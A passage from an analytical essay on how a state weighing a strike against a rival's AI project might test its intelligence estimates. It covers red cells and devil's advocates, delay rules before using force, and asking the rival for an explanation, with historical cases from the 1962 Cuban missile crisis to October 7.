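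A team ordered to argue for the lower estimate is especially valuable before a strike. Garthoff writes that Cold War analysts leaned towards the worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would only lead the country to buy too much insurance. That reasoning doesn't apply to A, because an overestimate could lead it to bomb a harmless campus. The team would have to build the best commercial explanation for everything A has seen. It should also check for mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. Pipes thought this had led American analysts to underestimate Moscow by crediting it with their own restraint. It could lead A to overestimate B, because if A's laboratories and officials are racing towards superintelligence, its analysts may assume that B is too.

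A should give the teams questions that evidence could settle. Asking whether B seeks dominance through AI would produce an essay much like the one Pipes's panel wrote. A would learn more by asking how many advanced chips the campus is running, how long the suspected training run would take on them, and whether a second site holds a copy of the model. A must also address B's intentions, because analysts who never discuss a rival's aims tend to assume them, as Team B rightly argued. It can do this by asking each team for indicators that would show, over the next two months, whether B planned to use the system against A.

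Each team should also make forecasts that A can score before its leaders decide. Later readers could use the Backfire figure to check the 1976 panel's judgment, but only after more than seven years. If the team arguing for the higher estimate keeps predicting chip deliveries that never arrive, the mixed panel can take that into account before the leaders decide.

To avoid the mismatch of 1976, A could begin with anonymous written exchanges. A young analyst who knows how B's chips work might argue well in writing against a former minister who would overwhelm her in a meeting. When the two sides meet, their speakers should be of equal rank.

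Pipes's panel found twelve weeks too short, and A's leaders may have even less time, so A would have to recruit and clear its experts before any crisis. It should also plan for leaks. If newspapers obtained only the more alarming paper, the president could face a public demand to attack while the other team was still writing. A could lower that risk by having both teams deliver on the same day and by preparing a summary of both cases to publish if either paper leaked.

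## Red cells and devil's advocates

A full contest between rival teams takes months to organise, so State A could instead give a few people the job of disagreeing. Governments call such a group a red cell or red team. A person who does the job alone is called a devil's advocate, after the Catholic Church official who used to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Officials use these names for three different tasks:

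| Task | Question about State B's campus | What A should do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | What is the best case that our judgment is wrong? | Check the arguments and ignore any probability that comes with them |
| Playing the rival | If we ran B, what would we be doing there, and how would we respond to an attack? | Revise *q* and *W*, and look for explanations nobody has considered |
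| Independent estimate | Starting afresh, how likely is it that the project is dangerous? | Combine it with the analysts' own value of *p* |

Leaders can easily overlook the value of playing the rival. People playing B's leaders might say that they would have copied the model to another site as soon as A began making threats, or that they could not stay in office without retaliating. Either answer could rule out a strike even if everyone still agreed about *p*.

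### Where to put the dissenters

American officials argued over how to set up such a group after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and the US agencies gave no clear warning. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) uses declassified files to trace what became of the idea.

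Colby's staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and in November 1974 they circulated a paper of options. These ranged from a temporary challenger for a single estimate to a permanent office as large as the one that managed the national estimates. Most of the managers who would have had to work with the challenger disliked the idea. Some said that a person playing a part drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows they are acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary paper when the agencies had no reason to think it was right. Colby's staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any effect.

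Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought the challenger should try to influence the analysts, not the president, by reminding them of what they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. He wanted someone who did not share their preconceptions or read all the daily reporting, and he valued a fresh perspective above deep knowledge.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which the agencies would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The officer would follow the paper from start to finish and, in the most serious cases, help write a report for the director. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

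An estimate that could lead A to bomb B would meet any of Wilson's conditions, but A would still have to decide whether the cell is permanent, who staffs it and whom it reports to. A standing cell already has its clearances and knows where to find the files, though its colleagues may get used to discounting it. A temporary one brings a fresher view, but leaders choose its members and decide when it starts. Insiders see more of the evidence, but their promotion may depend on the people they contradict. Outsiders can speak more freely but see only what the agency shows them. If the cell reports to the manager whose work it is criticising, the manager can suppress its paper. If it reports only to the president, a president who dislikes the official estimate can use the cell to get a different one.

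### The CIA Red Cell

The idea got a permanent unit only after another failure, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within two days of them, George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, set up a group called the Red Cell. He wanted people who would take their analysis "to a whole new zip code", according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes a small group, mainly of CIA analysts, that concentrated at first on terrorist threats. Tenet told it to provoke thought and did not expect authoritative assessments.

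Two of the red cell's declassified papers, written in the days before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, discuss the possibility that Saddam Hussein would go into exile. One is numbered 107, so if the cell numbered its reports in order, it was writing about six a month. But nobody appears to have assigned a red team to challenge the prevailing view on the most important question of that period, whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A unit can write many original papers on unusual topics without examining the judgment on which a war depends.

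Marchio calls the cell a success but doesn't name any estimate or decision that it changed. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that the cell failed, because a memo that changed a president's mind would probably stay secret. The official commission on the Iraq intelligence failure wanted something more confrontational, and in 2005 it called for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It said that these groups must not simply take a harder line than the analysts, which it considered Team B's mistake.

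### The bin Laden estimates

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows what can happen when a president receives a red team's estimate. In early 2011 CIA analysts thought he might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, which they had found by following a man they believed to be his former courier. The evidence was circumstantial, and the owner could also have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

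*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on journalists' accounts of a March meeting where President Obama asked his advisers for the odds. The head of the CIA team on the case said 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most estimates were around 80%, and a few were as low as 40% or 30%. The lowest came from a red team told to question the evidence. In the last week of April, days before the raid, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had people new to the case review it again.

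Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". He reportedly concluded that the odds were about even, and a week after the raid he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have combined the numbers. They ask the reader to imagine two urns, one with 40 red marbles in every 100 and the other with 80. Someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one. In the same way, a leader who hears 40% from one analyst and 80% from another, and finds them equally credible, should act as if the chance were 60%. Any other figure would give one of them more weight than the leader thinks they deserve. Four equally credible estimates from the Abbottabad debate would give

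(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 69%

They suspect that Obama leaned towards the low figures out of caution, or fell back on fifty-fifty, as people often do when a problem is confusing. They also argue that he should have discounted the red team's figure, because the team had been told to be sceptical. Without the red team's figure, the average would have been 78%. The person who led the search may have become too attached to the case, and excluding that estimate as well would have lowered the average to 70%.

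These differences could decide whether A attacks. Its strike threshold is 60%, so its president would attack after averaging the four figures but not after deciding that the odds were even. An advocate's figure would also have moved the average by nine points, even though the advocate had not been asked for an honest estimate.

*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the website of the economist John Kay, disputes this reading of Obama. It argues that he meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that the percentages disguised this, not that he had calculated even odds. That is a fair reading, since he did say that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". But he still had to weigh the risk of raiding a stranger's house against the risk of letting bin Laden escape, and the result of that comparison is different at 30% than at 95%. Friedman and Zeckhauser are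 more convincing about how to make the choice than about what Obama meant.

Averaging estimates is right only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said they had, and that they differed because of past experience. He had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of partial information. When people hold different evidence, an average can be badly wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns that it is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of large, unannounced air exercises and goes to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should be above 40%.

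Likelihood ratios show how far above. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Moving from there to 30% implies a likelihood ratio of about 8.1, and moving to 40% implies one of about 12.7. If the two facts are independent signs of an attack, the ratios multiply:

(1 / 19) × 8.1 × 12.7 = 5.4

Odds of 5.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 84%. Before A's officials combine a red cell's estimate with the analysts', they need to ask whether the two groups read the same files.

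Friedman and Zeckhauser propose giving a president a single probability and a statement of how much new information might change it. A president cannot use a spread of opinions between 30% and 95% to judge how much the probability might change, because people can disagree widely even when the evidence will never improve.

### Israel's contrary-view unit

Israeli military intelligence has kept a permanent devil's advocate department since 1974. It created the department after an official inquiry into the surprise attack of October 1973, to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. According to Al Majalla, the department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, comes from an Aramaic saying that means "the opposite turned out to be true".

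By September 2023 the Israeli army believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by the television station Channel 12 that he made the contrary case four times in seven days:

- On 21 September he sent a written note to senior military and political decision-makers.
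- On 26 September he sent another note and spoke at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment.
- On 27 September he repeated the argument at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Ten days after the last warning, Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people and abducting more than 250.

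The details come from a letter the officer wrote in December, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to show that they had seen the attack coming. But he gave dates and said his notes had gone to many people, so his superiors could easily have exposed a false claim.

As reported, his argument was about why Hamas might want a fight. It gave no date, place or method, and a reader who accepted it might have prepared for rockets. Others had evidence about the method. In May 2022, military intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for invading southern Israel, but most senior officers who discussed it thought it was a guide for building up forces, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, says he first heard of the plan after the war had begun. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service, warned that Hamas was rehearsing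 the plan. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me," as quoted in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024).

No public account suggests that anyone combined the unit's argument about motive with the NCO's evidence about means. Like the two analysts at 30% and 40%, the unit and the NCO each had part of a case that would have been much stronger if combined. A unit that challenges the consensus using published assessments and diplomatic news will miss such evidence unless it can also read the raw reports and talk to the junior people who write them.

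Even a complete case might have failed. The army's own investigation, released in February 2025, found that commanders regarded Gaza as a secondary threat and were sure that intelligence would warn them of any attack, according to TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe*. People who expect an unmistakable warning may treat a colleague's argument as mere opinion. A later committee of experts appointed by the army found that army units had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but that the army still did not raise its readiness (TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*). These findings come from the army's examination of itself, because Benjamin Netanyahu's government resisted a state commission of inquiry, and they contain little about the politicians who reportedly received the notes.

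Hanauer and Connell put most of the blame on leaders who refused to give up their assumptions. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a former lieutenant colonel in military intelligence adds that the analysts working on Lebanon formed a large network and regularly challenged one another, whereas Israel relied on a small group to understand Hamas. He says colleagues dismissed dissenters as tedious, unprofessional or too inexperienced. This is one officer's view of a department he did not work in, but A could easily be in the same position, with perhaps hundreds of people who understand B's navy and six who understand B's AI laboratories.

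A unit ordered to contradict the consensus, whatever it is, can guard against both missed threats, as in Israel's failure, and the false alarms that would lead to a mistaken strike. If A's analysts had decided that the campus was dangerous, the unit would have to argue that it was harmless. But its readers know it would have objected anyway, so they may stop noticing when it really is worried.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

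Psychologists later found some support for the managers who complained in 1974 that a devil's advocate was artificial. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more original thinking and better solutions, while role-played dissent tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

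Assigned dissent can still be useful. A 1990 meta-analysis of experiments by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* also assessed it favourably. The two sets of results are compatible, because an assigned advocate can be better than no challenge but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. However, a sincere dissenter in an intelligence agency has a career to protect, unlike the volunteers in laboratory experiments.

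The NCO in Unit 8200 was a sincere dissenter. She sent three warnings in six months, according to Lawfare. The intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, later told a court that he had arranged a discussion to challenge the prevailing view. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* reports that he did not invite her or let her present her assessment. A could use its red cell to prevent this. Besides writing its own objections, the cell could find analysts who already doubt the official view and bring them before the people who will decide.

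### How to recognise a failed red cell

The easiest warning sign to check is when the cell received the evidence. If it starts work only after military planners have chosen aim points and the president has promised the public that B will never finish its system, it can delay the attack but is unlikely to change the estimate. A review as late as Leiter's is still worth holding because it may find a gross error, but it cannot replace a challenge made while the analysts are still forming their view.

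A cell can also turn into a ritual, in which it writes papers, officials thank it, and nobody answers its arguments. To check for this, A's leaders could ask for one estimate from the past year that the analysts changed because of the cell, or one objection that they rejected in writing with reasons. If nobody can produce either, the cell probably has no effect. Ritual may have been part of the trouble in Israel. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* describes a letter in which intelligence reservists complained that the army still had no structured way to ensure that dissenting voices were heard. They asked the army to set up a critical oversight body, although it had set one up in 1974.

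A cell is most dangerous when it makes a weak judgment look tested. Hearing that a red team reviewed the judgment can reassure a cabinet even if the team had two days and never saw the key intercept. Amidror's lawyers cited his discussion as proof that he had tried to undermine the army's assumptions. An endorsement from a cell that could not have found the mistake should not raise *p*, so A's leaders should ask what the cell saw, how long it had, who chose its members and which of its objections remain unanswered.

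### A red cell for State B's campus

A red cell reviewing the case against the campus would need people who have trained frontier models. They would know how often a promising result in a small model disappears in a larger one. They could also judge whether intercepted messages about an unfinished training run point to a breakthrough or to engineers restarting a job after a hardware fault, while an analyst without that experience might find every such message alarming.

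Shryock would probably have worried that these recruits, new to intelligence work and used to the assumptions of their own industry, would be prone to mirror-imaging. A should mix them with someone who has run a commercial cloud business, someone who reads B's language and knows its companies, and a capable researcher who doubts that a decisive system is near. Those who play B's leaders should know how B's government makes decisions, because even brilliant engineers from A would otherwise make the choices they would make themselves.

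To avoid the AI companies' conflicts of interest, A would do better with former employees who have sold their shares. It would have to keep them up to date, since someone who left a laboratory two years ago may misjudge what is now possible.

The cell should see the raw reports and the target file as well as the finished estimate. A should use the cell even for a covert cyberattack, because four or five more people add little to the risk of a leak and may be the only outside check.

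The red cell should send its paper at the same time to the chief analyst and to the official who will advise the president on the strike. The analysts should have to answer each objection in writing before the leaders meet.

A can test the red cell in advance. An organiser could disguise the al-Shifa case as a story about a data centre, with three alarming findings that all come from one informant, and see whether the members notice the shared source. If they don't, A can change the membership or the method before a real decision depends on the cell.

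## Required delays before force is used

A red cell can do nothing if the president orders the strike before its paper arrives. State A could guard against this with a rule that bars an attack until a set time has passed or certain people have given their views. During the delay, new evidence may come in, the shock of the first briefing may wear off, and a junior official's doubts may reach the top. The officer who suspected a mistake over the target in Belgrade got through on the night of the attack, so a one-day delay might have saved the embassy.

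Several quite different rules can slow a president down:

- A fixed waiting period bars the order until, say, ten days after the analysts deliver their estimate. It adds time, but nobody has to use the time well.
- A required consultation makes the president hear particular people first, such as the chief dissenter or the leaders of the legislature. The president can then ignore them.
- A second authorization lets another official, such as the defence minister, refuse. It may take only a minute.
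- A legislative vote needs a majority of perhaps several hundred people, usually in public. It takes longest and is the most likely to warn the target.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose new intercepts about State B's campus raise *p* to 70%, which is above A's 60% strike threshold. With *L* at 100, *W* at 30 and *q* at 0.5, a strike today is better than doing nothing by

(0.7 × 0.5 × 100) − 30 = 5

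Now suppose A could wait for a conclusive answer from a source inside B's laboratory. There is a 70% chance that the answer will be "dangerous", and A would then strike and gain (0.5 × 100) − 30 = 20. Otherwise A would leave the campus alone and gain nothing, but it would avoid paying 30 to bomb a harmless building. Before the answer comes, waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. If there is a 10% chance that the opportunity closes in the meantime, because B finishes its system or moves it, the value falls to

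0.9 × 14 = 12.6

That is still two and a half times the value of striking at once. Waiting remains the better choice until the chance of losing the opportunity reaches about 64% (1 − 5/14). This is the chance of losing it if the project is dangerous, since A loses nothing by missing an opportunity to bomb a harmless campus.

Real answers are seldom conclusive. If the source is right 80% of the time, a report of danger would raise *p* to 90% and a reassuring report would lower it to 37%. A would strike only after a report of danger, and waiting would be worth about 8.5 after allowing for the same 10% risk. If the source is right only 60% of the time, a report of danger would raise *p* to 78% and a reassuring report would lower it to 61%. Both are above the threshold, so A would strike after either report, and waiting would be worth 4.5, less than striking now. Before agreeing to wait, A should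 ask what answer would change its mind and whether that answer could arrive in time.

### Six days in October 1962

The best-known case of leaders using a delay well is the Cuban missile crisis, though no rule made them wait. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He asked that day how long he had before the missiles could be fired, and gathered that nobody could tell (CIA 1962 transcript). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, mentioned a blockade, but the talk was mostly of air strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision*. Kennedy said he was certain that the United States should at a minimum take out all the known missiles (State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*). His military chiefs disagreed, and that evening's discussion shows that they would rather have done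 nothing than hit only the medium-range missiles (University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*).

Over the next few days the advisers learned more. Intelligence officials had told Kennedy on the first evening that the missiles probably burned solid fuel, because the photographs showed no oxygen equipment, but the missiles used liquid fuel. New photographs revealed sites for missiles with about twice the range. By 20 October the advisers also had a formal estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through a blockade. McNamara cited it, according to the minutes reproduced by JFK: The Last Speech (*Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, 2026).

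The forecast for an air strike on the missiles in Cuba got worse within a day. On 20 October General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, planned to tell Kennedy that there was "every reasonable chance of hitting all those missiles", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. On 21 October he told Kennedy that a strike would hit 90% of the known missiles at best. By then Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade, which he announced on 22 October.

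That December Kennedy told interviewers that the 15 or so people he consulted had frequently changed their views over five or six days. If he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he said, he would probably have chosen less prudently (The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962)). He also recalled that several members of Congress, who heard the evidence only on the last day, had wanted a different course. Two senior senators had urged an invasion. Kennedy thought the members would have come to agree with him if they had spent five days on the alternatives, which suggests that a hurried legislative vote may not restrain a president.

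Not everyone became more cautious with time. On 19 October the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, the treasury secretary and the head of the CIA favoured a quick air strike, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the same meeting that after a sleepless night he had come to favour one too.

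The Americans also did not learn the most dangerous facts during the delay. The Soviets had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and tactical nuclear warheads that American intelligence had not detected. Kennedy wanted an invasion force ready to follow the air strike, and the Soviets could have used nuclear weapons against it as it landed. Kennedy's advisers were still badly underestimating *W* when they made their choice.

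This case supports only limited conclusions. Kennedy was judging his own success two months later, and nobody knows what an air strike would have led to. He was also unusually lucky to have time. George points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that Kennedy could deliberate because the spy plane found the missiles before they were ready to fire, and that an earlier decision to avoid flights over western Cuba had nearly prevented this early discovery. The Bay of Pigs landing is a counterexample, since officials had planned it for about a year and Kennedy said in the same interview that their advice had been unanimous and wrong.

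The comparison is even weaker for an AI project. Kennedy's advisers knew from the photographs that the missiles were there, so they spent most of the week on how to respond. State A would be unsure what it was looking at. Six more days of satellite pictures might not improve its estimate of *p*, though its planners would have time to find out that *q* was lower than they had claimed.

### Six minutes in November 1979

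A much shorter delay was enough on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A simulated attack had somehow entered the live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) explained the incident to President Carter, in an account written mainly by Harold Brown, his defence secretary. Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within sixty seconds. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing, and neither did the satellites that watch for launches. In under six minutes, officers had concluded that the attack was not real.

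They were following a written procedure. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a ladder of required consultations:

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare what their sensors show.
2. If a threat seems possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.
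3. If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980 the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second stage, and none reached the third. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the object itself, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one usually doesn't affect the other. Three reviewers reading the same intercepts would lack this independence.

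Accounts of the military response conflict. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

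According to one story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979. Kimball, using documents declassified later, puts it on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip caused another false warning of an attack. If the story is true, on either date, the warning procedure came closer to involving the president than the official count of conferences implies.

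During the June alarm, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because he was under orders to alert them at any sign of attack. Commanders later changed the rule so that he would normally first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. This comparison takes very little time and would have exposed the error.

The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the safeguards were as good as officials claimed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same alarm during a serious crisis with Moscow might have led jumpier officers to launch bombers or worse. State A would face its alarm in such a crisis. It would also have no physical test to settle the matter. A missile warning can be checked against radar, and it is clear within half an hour whether missiles have landed, but a claim that B's system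 is nearly decisive could stay in doubt for months. A can still copy the preparation by deciding now which separate sources should confirm an alarm about the campus, and by treating a lack of confirmation as a reason to hold off.

### Treaties that made states wait

Governments have also promised one another to wait. In 1913 and 1914 William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state, signed treaties with 30 countries. If diplomacy could not settle a dispute, the two sides agreed to send it to a five-member commission, which normally had a year to report. Neither side could begin hostilities before the report, but both were free to act as they chose afterwards. Bryan hoped the delay would let tempers cool and facts emerge.

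The treaties had no real test. Germany, which the United States fought in 1917, never signed one. Governments first used a commission in the early 1990s, when the United States and Chile had one set compensation for a 1976 car bombing in Washington.

In Article 12 of the 1919 League of Nations Covenant, all members made a similar promise. They agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the decision. In October 1925 Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border shooting. The Council reminded both governments of their obligation to wait, and Greece withdrew and later paid compensation. But Greece was a small state facing great powers that agreed with one another.

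Italy was harder to restrain. After Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed in December 1934, arbitrators studied the incident and on 3 September 1935 blamed neither side. Article 12 of the League of Nations Covenant therefore barred war until December. Italy had spent the months of arbitration shipping an army to East Africa, and it invaded on 3 October. The League Council found that Italy had broken Article 12, but the sanctions that followed did not stop it. The Bryan treaties had relied more on publicity than on force to keep states from using a delay to prepare for war. The Covenant's threat of sanctions worked no better when members were unwilling to bear the burden of imposing them.

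If two states each promised to wait 30 days before attacking the other's AI projects, the promise would mainly help prevent attacks based on an honest mistake. It would give a state that feared it was wrong a respectable reason to hold back. It would do less to stop a state that had already made up its mind, which could spend the 30 days choosing aim points.

### Congress, the president and a second signature

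Domestic rules might work better, because officials and courts can object when a president breaks them. The main American rule on the use of force, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and to report within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves, the president must withdraw the forces within 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal.

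The 60 days begin after the fighting has started, so they do not delay a first strike. An attack on B's campus could be over in a night, like the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump reported that attack to Congress the following day. Presidents have also read the law narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and could continue past the deadline. Only the duty to consult could help catch a mistake before a strike, but its wording lets the president judge when consultation is possible.

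Nuclear weapons have prompted stricter proposals. An American president can order their use, and although officers check that the order is genuine, nobody has the legal power to veto it. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a less strict rule, under which the defence secretary would certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Congress has not adopted either proposal.

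A second signature protects best against a president who is impulsive or unwell. It protects much less against a false estimate, because the defence secretary has probably read the same briefing and believes it. The president can also replace an official who refuses. When President Nixon wanted a special prosecutor dismissed in October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. The third official in line complied the same evening, but the public knew at once that something was wrong.

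If A adopts such a rule for strikes on AI projects, the second official should have to meet the red cell without the president and sign a statement of the attack's assumptions about the site's location, function and danger. The official would then be checking the intelligence estimate as well as the president's state of mind.

### The approval of sabotage

Cyberattacks and covert sabotage may never come before a legislature. American law requires the president to sign a written finding that any covert action supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. Members who are told can object in private but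 cannot veto the operation, and the law sets no waiting period.

The military's offensive cyber operations follow different rules, which are less public. A 2012 directive by President Obama, which Edward Snowden leaked the next year, required presidential approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a memorandum that the government has not published in full. According to officials and press reports, the memorandum let the defence secretary approve more operations without a long review by other departments. That year Congress also classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the requirement for a presidential finding. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive operation.

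The purpose was speed, which is reasonable for blocking a hacker, but B might respond to an operation that wrecks a frontier training run as it would to a bombing. Under the public rules, the number of people who must review the evidence depends partly on which agency carries out the operation. A could instead base its delay on the expected harm, so that a cyberattack meant to destroy a campus would need the same review as a missile strike.

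There is usually time for a delay. Intruders may need months to get into a well-defended network, and reviewers can examine the case for sabotage during that time. The risk is that B discovers the intruders before A has decided whether to attack.

### When the rule fails or time is short

Whoever makes a delay rule can waive it. In June 2025 President Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to attack Iran, then attacked within days. No domestic rule will stop a leader who is determined to strike and has obedient commanders. But most of the leaders in earlier cases were not trying to evade a check. Nobody in Washington wanted to bomb the Chinese embassy, and nobody would have resisted a routine delay. A can make a waiver uncomfortable for a determined leader by requiring that a signed explanation go to the second official and selected legislators before the attack.

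General Taylor made a more practical objection to the blockade in 1962. According to the Joint Chiefs' notes, he said, "If we wait, they'll have time to hide them." B could likewise use a delay to move chips underground, or simply to copy its model. In the example with a conclusive answer and a 10% risk of losing the opportunity, waiting stops being worthwhile if B's precautions cause even a modest fall in *q*, from 0.5 to below about 0.38.

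How much a delay helps B depends largely on whether B knows it has started. Kennedy kept his discoveries secret for six days, so the Soviets had no reason to rush. A can do the same if its waiting period starts with an internal estimate rather than a public accusation. B cannot move thousands of chips and their power supply in ten days without being seen. It can copy a finished model in hours, but a careful B would have done that already, in which case *q* was low before the delay began. Making the rule public does give B some advantage, because B would know that it had at least ten days after any open threat.

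The hardest case is a breakthrough so fast that ten days is too long. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might develop slowly, but also that it might arrive very quickly, and they expect miscalculation to be likelier when leaders face floods of AI-generated data under time pressure. The formula gives a rough limit. This table shows how long A could wait, from a *p* of 70%, before striking at once became the better choice:

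| Chance each day that the opportunity closes | Conclusive answer | Answer right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51 days | 31 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 6 days |
| 30% | 3 days | 2 days |

If the daily risk really is 30%, a fixed ten-day rule is harmful and A needs a shorter one. But that risk is an estimate, and an official who wants a strike will be tempted to say there is no time to wait. A should make the analysts defend the estimate as they defend *p*.

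In his discussion of nuclear warning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) observes that speed pushes leaders towards snap judgments, but that machines that detect a missile launch sooner could give them more time to think. The equivalent for A would be to monitor large AI projects long before any crisis, so that it has already studied the campus carefully when an alarm comes.

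A strike also takes time to prepare. On the fifth day of the Cuban crisis, the Joint Chiefs were still planning for an air strike two or three days later. If A's bombers need three days to get ready, a three-day review that starts with the order to prepare does not delay the attack.

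## Asking the rival for an explanation

State A can use a delay to ask State B for clarification, since B is the one party that may already know the answer. Asking risks much less than striking, and B might clear the matter up in a day. But B would deny the accusation whether or not it was guilty, so A has to decide beforehand what kind of answer it would believe.

### When a denial is evidence

Suppose intercepts have raised *p* to 70%, above A's 60% strike threshold, and A asks whether the campus is building a decisive system. A harmless B would say no 99% of the time and a guilty B 97% of the time. After hearing "no", A should put *p* at

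(0.7 × 0.97) / (0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 69.6%

which is practically where it started.

An answer that A can check is stronger evidence. B might reply that the campus runs a shopping service, name the company, and hand over a year of power bills that A can compare with its own pictures of the cooling plant. Suppose a harmless B would do this 60% of the time and a guilty B could manage it 15% of the time. The first figure is not higher because some innocent governments would refuse out of pride or to protect trade secrets. Such an answer would then lower *p* to 37%, and a failure to give one would raise it to 83%.

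A refusal is much weaker evidence of guilt if B refuses everybody. If a harmless B would disclose its records only 10% of the time and a guilty B 2.5% of the time, a refusal raises *p* only to 72%. A should estimate these probabilities before it asks, because afterwards almost any reply can look like confirmation.

A rival's answer can be detailed and still be impossible to check. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors later presented medical evidence for this story in America and persuaded several scientists. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and researchers who mapped the victims found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Such a map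 could have exposed the lie in 1980, but nobody outside the Soviet Union was able to make one then.

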